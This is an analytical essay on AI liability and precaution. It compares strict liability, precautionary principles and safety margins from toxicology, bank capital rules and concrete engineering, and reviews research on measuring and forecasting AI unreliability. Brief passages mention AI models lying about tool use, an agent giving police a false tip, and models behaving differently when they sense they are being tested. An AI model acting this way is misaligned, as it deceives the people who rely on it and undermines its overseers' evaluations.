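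One could also apply strict liability only to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that the line is hard to draw. If attacking a power grid without human help counts as abnormally dangerous, a court would have to decide whether finding flaws in complex software does too, and then whether finding flaws in simple software does. These abilities differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to cause, which negligence already takes into account. The criticism is fair, but legislatures often set rough limits, and a speed limit is useful even though 71 miles per hour is hardly more dangerous than 70. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would similarly choose between negligence, products liability and strict liability depending on the setting.

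### Benefits to third parties

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, while much of the good they do earns them nothing. Suppose again that a release would earn $2 million and cause $3 million of expected harm, but would also be worth $5 million to people who pay the developer nothing. For instance, volunteers might use the model to find and fix security flaws in free software. Society would gain $4 million (2 + 5 − 3), but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $1 million, so it would not release the model. A court applying negligence could count the $5 million and decide that the release was reasonable.

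Shavell answers that governments should pay for the benefits separately. With a $5 million subsidy, the developer would release the model, compensate the victims and still make $4 million. In principle, this is better than leaving the victims uncompensated so that everyone else can benefit. Weil also supports subsidies, including prizes for research breakthroughs.

Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could measure the benefits of a technology as versatile as AI, and adds that a general subsidy would not change how a model behaves. For example, a developer might earn one cent each time its model answers a question about safe doses of a common medicine. Each answer might be worth $2 to the user but cause an average of ten cents of harm, because a few people use the information to hurt themselves. Under strict liability, the developer would lose nine cents per answer, so it would train the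 model to refuse. A grant of $100 million would not change this, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered. Only a payment for each useful answer would help, and a government could hardly set millions of such payments.

Weil expects customers to cover the cost through higher prices. That could work for the medicine questions, since users who gain $2 from an answer might pay ten cents more for it. Strict liability could also exempt injuries to users who chose the service, which would exclude several of Ramakrishnan's examples, including a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Weil's own argument is strongest for harm to strangers, who cannot switch to another service.

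Neither reply helps the volunteers who fix free software, because the people they protect are nobody's customers. Another difficult case is a model that teaches programming so well that one of its students learns to break into strangers' accounts. The victims are strangers, but so are most of the people who benefit from the other students' work. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer should not have to pay merely because its model taught the thief to program, and most courts would probably agree. The case for strict liability is stronger when the agent itself commits the theft, because a developer can forbid its agents to steal without making them much less useful to honest users.

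## The view that uncertainty calls for precaution before release

Strict liability makes a developer pay after its system has hurt someone. That helps less if the harm is irreversible or too large for any company to pay for. Supporters of precaution want the law to apply earlier, when the developer is deciding whether to release the system and nobody knows how dangerous it is.

The precautionary principle comes from environmental and health policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of the harm the principle was meant to prevent. Regulators ignored the danger because there was no proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time the proof arrived, it was too late to prevent much of the damage. But people mean different things by the principle, and the differences matter to a developer whose tests are inconclusive.

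Suppose a company wants to sell a town an AI agent that controls the chlorine at the town's waterworks. The agent has never added too much chlorine in a simulator, but the company's engineers disagree about whether the simulator is realistic. Nobody can credibly estimate the probability of a mass poisoning.

### Three versions of the principle

The mildest version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, from 1992. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The declaration is about the environment and addresses states, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy. If a $5,000 mechanical limiter on the chlorine pump would prevent an overdose, the company could not refuse to fit one just because nobody had proved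 that the agent would ever need it. The company would not have to delay the sale or run more tests.

A stronger version came out of a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for precautionary measures when an activity "raises threats of harm", and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Because its tests were inconclusive, the company has not met that burden and could not sell the agent yet. The town would also have to consider the alternatives, including leaving its human operators in charge of the chlorine.

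The Wingspread Statement doesn't specify how much proof is enough. Critics have taken it to demand certainty, which no test can provide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misconception, since the proponent must show safety only up to some threshold. Placing the burden of proof on the proponent also gives companies a reason to run tests, whereas a company that may sell until somebody proves harm has a reason not to look for it.

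The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a third version in 2006, based on the maximin rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein's *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* quotes Gardiner's illustration. With option A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. With option B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B seems the sensible choice.

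Maximin would be a terrible rule for everyday life, because it would keep people from crossing a road. Gardiner therefore restricts it to cases that meet four conditions: nobody has reliable probabilities, people care fairly little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable results, and the bad outcome is realistic. Hopster, another philosopher, notes that scholars who disagree about almost everything else in the precautionary principle seem to agree that the bad outcome must be realistic.

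If the agent would save the town $20,000 a year and the operators have managed safely for decades, the waterworks probably meets all four conditions. The town should then turn the agent down unless a safeguard rules out the poisoning. But if the uncertain system is a model that searches for new antibiotics, people care very much about the gain, so the second condition fails and Gardiner's rule doesn't apply. Most general-purpose models are more like the antibiotic model than the waterworks agent.

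Of the three versions, only Wingspread's works much like a standard that rises with unpredictability. If every developer has to meet the same threshold of proof, the developer of a less predictable system will usually need more tests to meet it. The Rio version rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction but doesn't specify how much testing is required. Gardiner's version either applies or doesn't, and once it applies, more uncertainty doesn't change what it requires.

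### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance. Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. In the case of the two hospital schedulers, precaution seems to forbid adopting the learned one, which might kill a patient in a way nobody foresaw, and also keeping the rule-based one, which leads to two more deaths per 100,000 patients.

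Sunstein argues that people think the precautionary principle gives an answer because they notice only some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than gains they never had, and they worry about dangers that come easily to mind. For example, the news covers a patient killed by a new machine but not two patients who would have lived if the hospital had switched to it.

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, takes this objection seriously and thinks many of the usual replies fail. One reply is to require a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies. But the evidence for a precaution's side effects may also meet that minimum, in which case the principle again supports both taking and rejecting the precaution. Another reply is that a duty not to cause harm outweighs a duty to prevent it. That doesn't help much either, because regulation is itself a government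 action that can cause harm.

Steel's own reply relies on proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match how plausible and how severe the threat is. Steel divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

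A rule against anything that might kill someone fails the consistency test for the schedulers, so nobody may use it there. A narrower rule for the waterworks could be to prevent a system from killing a hundred people at once if there is credible evidence that it could. This rule counts against an unrestricted agent but not against the limiter, unless there is comparable evidence that a limiter could do the same. Keeping the agent out would also satisfy the rule, but it would cost the town $20,000 a year in lost savings, so the $5,000 limiter is the more efficient choice if it works.

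This answers the charge that precaution must forbid everything, but it makes the principle depend heavily on evidence. Suppose a biology model might help a terrorist make a pathogen or a laboratory make a vaccine against one. Thousands of people could die whether or not the developer releases it. Steel would have regulators adopt the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives a consistent answer. If a laboratory trial supports the fear and only a sales brochure supports the hope, regulators can decide against release by choosing a standard that the trial meets and the brochure doesn't. If both rest on plausible stories, no such standard exists, and the principle can't guide the decision, even though people wanted it for this kind of case.

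Sunstein has never opposed all precaution. In *Laws of Fear*, he proposes a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks, together with close attention to costs and benefits. In his more recent article on Knightian uncertainty, where people know what could happen but cannot assign probabilities, he accepts that strong protective measures are reasonable against a catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait and learn. AI is one of his examples.

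Sunstein thinks total ignorance of the odds is rare. An expert who cannot give an exact probability may be confident that it lies between 1% and 5%, and a range is often enough to make a decision. If a safety rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it without knowing where in that range they fall. Budgets are also limited, so a society that spends whatever it takes to prevent one catastrophe of unknown probability may have nothing left for the next, or for a less severe but still terrible harm that has a 90% chance of happening.

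### Waiting for evidence about AI

Much of the current debate about AI regulation is about what to do before the evidence is available. An article in Lawfare argues that governments should take a precautionary, maximin approach to AI and not wait until they can quantify its costs and benefits. By contrast, AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that risk frameworks based on the precautionary principle are a poor fit for language models, and that regulators should write rules for specific applications (AEI, 2024).

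In 2025, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence can be a way of never regulating, as it was for tobacco. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* the same year that AI policy should be guided by evidence and should also help produce it. These positions are closer than they sound. It can be sensible for a government to want strong evidence before it bans a model, since a ban may be very costly and people may learn little from it. It makes less sense to want strong evidence of danger before requiring a developer to test for it, because the evidence would mostly have to come from the tests.

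AEI's preference for specific rules is also compatible with a good deal of precaution. The waterworks limiter, for example, is a rule that is both specific and precautionary. Such a rule is harder to write for a model that customers will use for purposes nobody has listed.

### Tenfold factors in toxicology

Some professions have long quantified how much caution uncertainty calls for, though arguments about precaution can make such caution seem like a matter of temperament.

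Toxicologists give groups of animals different daily doses of a chemical and look for the highest dose at which they observe no harm. They divide that dose by ten because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. If the highest harmless dose in animals is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the acceptable daily dose for humans is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. If an important study is missing, regulators may divide by up to ten again, lowering the limit to as little as 0.05. Since 1996, American pesticide law has also required an extra tenfold margin for children, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe for them.

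Two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed the hundredfold margin in 1954. They did not derive it from a large body of data. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such factors as precautionary defaults, which regulators use until they have something better. Later researchers split each factor into parts, so a company with good measurements of how the human body absorbs and breaks down a chemical can use them in place of part of the default.

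One criticism is that multiplying the factors together makes the margin too large. Suppose each factor of ten is large enough for 95% of chemicals. If the sources of error are independent, each is as likely to make a chemical safer for humans as more dangerous, and the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve, then a hundredfold margin is large enough for about 99% of chemicals and a thousandfold margin for about 99.8%. Regulators may think they are asking for 95% protection when they are asking for much more. Other critics worry that the margin is too small, because people are exposed to many chemicals at once and tests usually cover one at a time.

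A more awkward criticism is that a company can benefit from testing badly under a safety factor, unless the starting dose is corrected for study size. Suppose 50 milligrams harms one animal in ten. A study with ten animals at that dose has a 35% chance of showing no harm (0.9 to the tenth power), while a study with fifty has a 0.5% chance. The company with the smaller study is therefore more likely to get the higher limit. In 1984, Kenny Crump proposed a remedy that many regulators now prefer. Toxicologists fit a curve to all the results and start from a cautious estimate of the dose that causes a set amount of harm. A small study makes the estimate less certain, which lowers the limit.

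### Bank models that are wrong too often

Banks that trade securities have to hold capital against losses, and regulators let some of them use their own models to work out how much. In the original version of the rule, the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The bank then compares the estimates with what actually happened over the last 250 trading days. A correct model should be exceeded two or three times. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and regulators set common standards, decided in 1996 that the capital requirement should be a multiple of the estimated loss, and that the multiple should rise with the number of exceptions:

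| Days on which losses exceeded the estimate | Multiple |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | 4 |

A bank with an average loss estimate of $20 million would need $60 million of capital if its model performed well that year, and $80 million if it performed very badly. The committee now calculates capital from a different measure of loss, with multiples from 1.5 to 2, but it has kept the principle that a bank with a worse model needs more capital.

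Of the three fields, banking regulation comes closest to penalizing a company for unpredictability itself. If two banks have the same estimated loss, the one whose losses have exceeded its estimates more often must hold more capital.

The test does not reliably separate good models from bad ones. An accurate model will have five or more exceptions in about 11% of years by chance. A model with twice the intended rate of exceptions will have four or fewer in about 44% of years, and so will escape any increase. The committee knew this, which is partly why it made the multiple rise in steps. Critics also called the basic multiple of three arbitrary and objected that the count does not reflect the size of the excess losses. Results from a quiet year are also a poor guide to how a model will perform in a crisis. In the crisis that began in 2007, several large banks had far more exceptions than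 their models allowed for.

Banks also learned to pass tests of their risk models by exaggerating their risks. Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang (2008) looked at 7,354 trading days at Canadian banks. Correct models would have produced about 74 exceptions, or days when losses exceeded the bank's estimate, and there were two. Exaggerating was cautious, but it made the estimates less useful to anyone who wanted to know the actual risks.

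### How strong is the concrete?

Engineers who design a building under the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, start from a concrete strength that only about 5% of the material should fall below. They do not use the average strength, since half of the concrete will be weaker than that. To find the 5% value, they take the average of the test results and subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how much the results vary. The multiple is larger if there are few tests.

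Suppose the samples have an average strength of 40 megapascals:

| Number of tests | Standard deviation | Multiple | Strength the engineer starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very many | 4 | 1.64 | 33.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.92 | 32.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.37 | 26.5 |
| Very many | 8 | 1.64 | 26.9 |

The third and fourth rows have almost the same result for different reasons. In the third, the concrete seems fairly uniform, but hardly anyone has tested it. In the fourth, everybody knows it varies a lot. More tests would help the engineer in the third row but not the one in the fourth, who needs a better supplier.

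The engineer then divides by a further safety factor, usually 1.5 for concrete and 1.15 for reinforcing steel, which varies less because it is made in a factory. Committees of engineers chose these factors, relying partly on long experience of which buildings stay up and partly on a target for ordinary buildings that corresponds to about a 7 in 100,000 chance of failure over fifty years. National authorities can change some of the factors.

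That figure is not a prediction. The Eurocodes acknowledge that real failures depend heavily on human error, which the factors leave out. Some engineers would like to replace the factors with a full calculation of probabilities. Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson (2011) objected that a safety factor also gives some protection against dangers to which nobody can assign a probability. A beam with spare strength may survive a load its designer never imagined. A safety factor is one of the few precautions in any field that work against the unforeseen, but it works only because most unforeseen problems with a beam are extra loads or weaknesses.

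### The European code's unnumbered margin

The EU now requires something like a safety margin for the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Its AI Act obliges their developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, but developers can show compliance by other means, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

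Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. Developers who sign the Code define tiers of risk, based mostly on what a model can do, and decide in advance which tiers are acceptable and with what safeguards. When they compare a model with these tiers, they must add a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its capabilities, and that people get round the safeguards. A developer may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable with the margin included, and it must give the AI Office the details.

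The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Suppose a company decides that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test of biological knowledge, and its new model scores 70. The company may release the model if the margin is 5 points, but not if it is 15, at least without further safeguards. The company picks the margin and must justify it to an office that has no official figure to compare it with. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also calls for "appropriate safety margins" in its sample safety framework for companies.

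The precautionary principle also appears by name in the Code's preamble, but it supports only a modest conclusion there, that developers should take current trends in the use and development of models into account when they identify risks. A less prominent passage goes further, recognising that developers will often have to use the most advanced methods available unless a simpler method can "conclusively" rule the risk out. A developer must therefore do more when it can't easily show that its model is harmless. Another passage ties the amount of scrutiny to the size of the risk, as the expected-harm view would. The Code doesn't settle whether uncertainty or size should prevail when a risk is probably small but very uncertain.

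These passages may also matter outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may indicate what people will expect of developers elsewhere. An American jury deciding whether a developer took reasonable care could well hear about the chapter.

### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than it had used before, although it had not found that the model needed them. Its policy at the time set a threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had to treat a model as having crossed this threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Opus 4 was the first model for which it could not show this.

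In one of the tests, Anthropic asked people to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. In its own analysis, Anthropic had treated anything up to 2.8 times as an acceptable increase in risk. The result was below that limit, but the margin was too narrow for a small trial whose scores varied a lot from person to person.

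This is the Wingspread rule on a small scale, with the developer bearing a burden of proof it had imposed on itself. It also fits Gardiner's conditions fairly well, because nobody knew the probability, the worst outcome was terrible and the safeguards required giving up relatively little. Anthropic made the model harder to steal and added filters that block conversations about such weapons. A research version of the filters from earlier that year increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but increased the computing needed to run the model by about 24%. Under Steel's efficiency requirement, filters like these would be preferable to withholding the model, provided they work.

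The weakness is that the company sets its own rule and can change it. According to a comparison of company policies by Future of Life Institute (2025), the version that applied to Opus 4 dates from 14 May, eight days before the release. That version had narrowed the new security standard, which no longer required Anthropic to stop certain sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which dropped the promise to hold back a model whenever the required safeguards were not ready. There may have been good reasons for both changes, but a builder cannot change the required safety factor for concrete shortly before a building opens.

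### What would one divide by ten?

In older fields, people can reduce risk by adjusting a known quantity. A smaller dose of a poison is nearly always safer, and more capital absorbs a larger loss. AI models have no obvious equivalent. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic tried to use computing power, and aimed for tests that would give a warning while a model was still about a factor of six below the dangerous level. But a model's computing power is only a rough guide to what it can do, and later versions of the policy dropped the figure.

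Some systems allow better precautions. A developer that is unsure about a shopping agent could limit each payment to $50 instead of $500, or start with a thousand customers instead of a million. If failures were ten times as common as it estimated, the lower payment limit would keep the total loss to about what it had expected at $500. The limiter on the chlorine pump works similarly. This approach suits harms that grow with use. It does much less against a model that could do its damage in a single conversation, because a terrorist could be among the first thousand users.

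The older fields also have long records of their own errors. Banks get 250 new results a year to check their predictions against, and engineers have tested many blocks of concrete by crushing them. An AI company replaces its models every few months, and the disasters it most wants to avoid have not happened, so it has no such failures to count. Language models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, which may change how they behave, a problem engineers don't have with concrete.

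A number is still worth setting despite all this. Lehman and Fitzhugh did not have much of a record in 1954 either. Once they had named a figure, other people could collect data and argue that it should be four or forty, which nobody can do with a word like "appropriate". Too large a margin would keep useful models from people who need them, and too small a one might falsely reassure everybody. But companies already choose a margin whenever they release a model, even if they never write it down.

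The Code offers the beginnings of a better method by requiring a margin to reflect, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company could compare the score each of its last twenty models got before release with the best score anyone later got out of it. If the early tests had fallen short by as much as 12 points, a model that scored 70 against a limit of 80 would need more safeguards, even if the company had thought a 5-point margin was enough. Regulators could raise the margin for companies whose tests had missed the most, as they do for banks, though they would have to watch for companies that exaggerate their early scores. The record would also cover only the abilities that somebody had thought to test.

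## Whether the unpredictability of a learned system can be measured

A rule that requires more testing of less predictable systems needs a way to identify them. Bank regulators can count the days when a bank's losses exceeded its model's estimate. Researchers have proposed several measures for AI, but each covers only one or two of the five properties that people call unpredictability.

Rabanser and colleagues define the broadest set of metrics, twelve in all, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. They borrowed their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

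### Two agents that succeed 60% of the time

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Researchers run each task several times and calculate p, the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. The score is the average over all tasks of:

(2p − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

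Suppose two agents handle refund requests for an airline, and each succeeds 60% of the time. The steady agent always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40. Every task contributes 1, so its outcome consistency is 1. The erratic agent solves each task 60% of the time, so every task contributes (2 × 0.6 − 1)², and its outcome consistency is 0.04. Once the airline knew which 40 kinds of request the steady agent fails, it could use that agent quite safely by sending those requests to its staff. It couldn't do this with the erratic agent, which might give any customer the wrong answer.

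Luck can make an erratic agent look steadier than it is. If each run has an independent 60% chance of success, the agent will succeed five times in a row on some tasks, and its expected consistency score from five runs is about 0.23. Only many more runs would bring that down towards 0.04. An early version of the paper contained a mistake in this calculation, which four readers spotted. Such mistakes are normal in research, but a company that failed a legal test because of one would have good reason to complain.

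A bigger problem is that improving an agent can lower its consistency score. Suppose the steady agent's developer gets it to solve each of the 40 difficult tasks half the time. Its success rate rises from 60% to 80%, but its outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.6. If the law required more testing for less consistent agents, this improvement would increase the amount of testing the developer had to do.

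### Rewording and confidence

Prompt robustness measures how sensitive an agent is to the wording of its instructions. It is the agent's success rate on reworded instructions divided by its success rate on the original ones, capped at 1. An agent that solves 80% of tasks as first written and 60% after rewording scores 0.75.

This ratio compares averages, so it can miss many changes on individual tasks. If an agent solves tasks 1 to 60 in the original wording and tasks 41 to 100 in the new wording, it scores a perfect 1, although rewording changed the result on 80 of the 100 tasks.

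Three more metrics use the confidence that the agent reports after each task:

- Calibration compares confidence with success. Researchers group tasks by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and actual success rate, and subtract the average gap from 1. Larger groups count for more.
- Discrimination measures whether confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success.
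- The Brier score reflects both. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The scores of an agent that solves 60 tasks out of 100 depend on what it reports (ties count as half, which is the usual convention):

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on every task | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
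| 60% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 90% on successes, 10% on failures | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The agent in the bottom row is slightly less well calibrated than the one in the middle row but far more useful, because users can tell from its confidence which answers to check.

There are metrics for inconsistency, sensitivity to small changes in input, and failures that come without warning. None of them covers an unknown failure rate or behaviour that nobody had thought of.

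### Two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, the airline simulation. They also wrote five rewordings of each instruction.

Over those 24 months, the models became substantially more accurate, but overall reliability (an average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score) improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Calibration improved, especially in Anthropic's models, but outcome consistency stayed low in both small and large models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

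The researchers list several limitations. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and another scaffold might produce a very different reliability profile. They also turned off the models' deliberate randomness, which may have made agents look more reliable than they are in ordinary use. They acknowledge that the choice of metrics is partly subjective.

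Faulty benchmarks can also make a system look less predictable than it is. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, measured calibration improved markedly, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

### Random errors and systematic ones

Another way to measure inconsistency is to ask how much of a model's error is random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide error into two parts:

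error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour scatters around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance.

They use squared error for coding tasks, so an agent that solves a task with probability p has an error of 1 − p. Of this, (1 − p)² is bias² and p(1 − p) is variance. The steady agent has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. The erratic agent has an error of 0.4, of which 0.24 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.6.

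The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on tasks that included science and general knowledge questions, coding problems and questions about safety. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors became.

Some of this is expected, because models spend longer on harder questions. But the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors in attempts longer than the median were noticeably more random than errors in shorter ones, although the longer attempts were right about as often. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less random on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the random share of error stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy.

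These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. If the pattern holds, inconsistency will matter more as companies give agents longer jobs. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to a tenth, but it doesn't help once an agent has acted, for example by issuing a refund or sending a tip to the police.

Error-incoherence would be a poor basis for a legal standard because it doesn't reflect how much error there is. An agent that fails at random once in a thousand attempts has an error-incoherence of 0.999, while an agent that fails the same 40% of tasks every time has an error-incoherence of 0. The measure also requires a known right answer, which many real tasks don't have.

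### Predicting which tasks will fail

Even a system that cannot judge its own answers may be predictable to somebody else. An average score does little to help that person predict its errors. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but a user cannot tell from that score which problems it will get wrong.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict a model's success on individual questions. The researchers wrote 18 rubrics that rate, from 0 to 5 or more, how much a question demands of various abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or social science. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

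They then trained a simple statistical predictor for each model, using the ratings and an estimate of how easily one could guess the answer. On average, with more accurate models counting for more, the predictors did as follows:

| Questions | Discrimination | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

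Random guessing would give a discrimination of 0.5, so these predictions are useful. They were worse on unfamiliar benchmarks, particularly for models that reason at length before answering. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o1, was less predictable than GPT-4o on familiar tasks. It answered 84% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, but its predictor had a discrimination of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for GPT-4o's.

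Few of the questions required an agent to act and adapt. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts agents' success on individual coding tasks, and finds that an agent's ability can be treated as the sum of two parts, one for the model and one for the scaffold. That would help a company that moves a tested model to a different tested scaffold, but the method does not yet cover entirely new agents.

A good discrimination score can also be misleading. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that predictors may score well by recognising hard tasks without being able to tell a good run from a bad one. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts at easy tasks and 10% at hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A predictor that knows only whether a task is easy has a discrimination score of 0.90. It can help decide which tasks to give the agent,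 but it can't identify which attempts at easy tasks will fail.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A model may answer a thousand test questions safely and still do something dangerous once millions of people use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate that risk from a small test. For each question, they measure the probability of a harmful answer, even if the model refuses when asked. A question that gets a harmful answer once in a million attempts would look harmless in an ordinary test.

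They found that the highest of these probabilities rises with the number of questions. Each tenfold increase in questions shrinks the logarithm of that probability by about the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance (10⁻⁶) of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

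The researchers fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest questions in each test and checked their forecasts against larger sets of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

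*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests a related idea on new questions. It starts with 309 questions and 25 rewordings of each, 7,725 in all. The paper uses 30% of them to estimate how often a question exceeds a given level of risk, and the estimates match the other 70% well. If 99.9% of questions stay below that level, the chance that at least one of 1,000 questions exceeds it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

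These methods address the unknown failure rate, the kind of unpredictability that most justifies extra testing. They produce a best estimate of the risk, which is the P in the Hand formula. A standard of care that rises with unpredictability also requires a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, which Jones and colleagues leave for later work. The methods also depend on future users asking the same kinds of question as the testers, which is unlikely if some users are trying to get round the safeguards.

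OpenAI has tried to make test questions more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed earlier users' conversations and had a new model write the next reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that they used about 1.3 million conversations and four models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, they recorded forecasts of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about its use of tools, before looking at any post-release data. When the frequency of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a forecast based on deliberately difficult prompts.

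Predicting the direction is easier than predicting the rate, but it is still a fair test because the forecasts could have failed it. The researchers found that agents that use tools were the hardest to simulate, because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other things outside the conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 was acting as this kind of agent when it gave the police a false tip.

### Forecasting the next model

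Developers could also measure unpredictability by forecasting what a new model will be able to do and checking the forecast afterwards. If their forecasts are usually accurate, they have less reason to expect a surprise.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of forecasting benchmark scores in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, used the oldest group to predict the next, then the oldest two to predict the third, and so on. The most accurate method used a model's release date to predict a general ability score, and that score to predict its result on each benchmark. Its typical error for the best models of their time was about 8 percentage points. The runner-up, which used people's ratings of chatbots as the general score, had a typical error of 9.5 points. Both figures are rough because there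 were few leading models to check the forecasts against.

Human forecasters have often done worse. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) took part in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI later made on four benchmarks, while experts in the field gave 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Short-range forecasts can fail too. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of the length of software task that AI could complete with a 50% success rate, which was clearly too low by early March.

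Prediction methods are less accurate when a new model is unlike the old ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates a new model's abilities by having judges compare its benchmark answers with those of models from the previous six months. The reasoning models of early 2025 were unlike the reference models, and the judges underestimated the new models' mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the ability scale.

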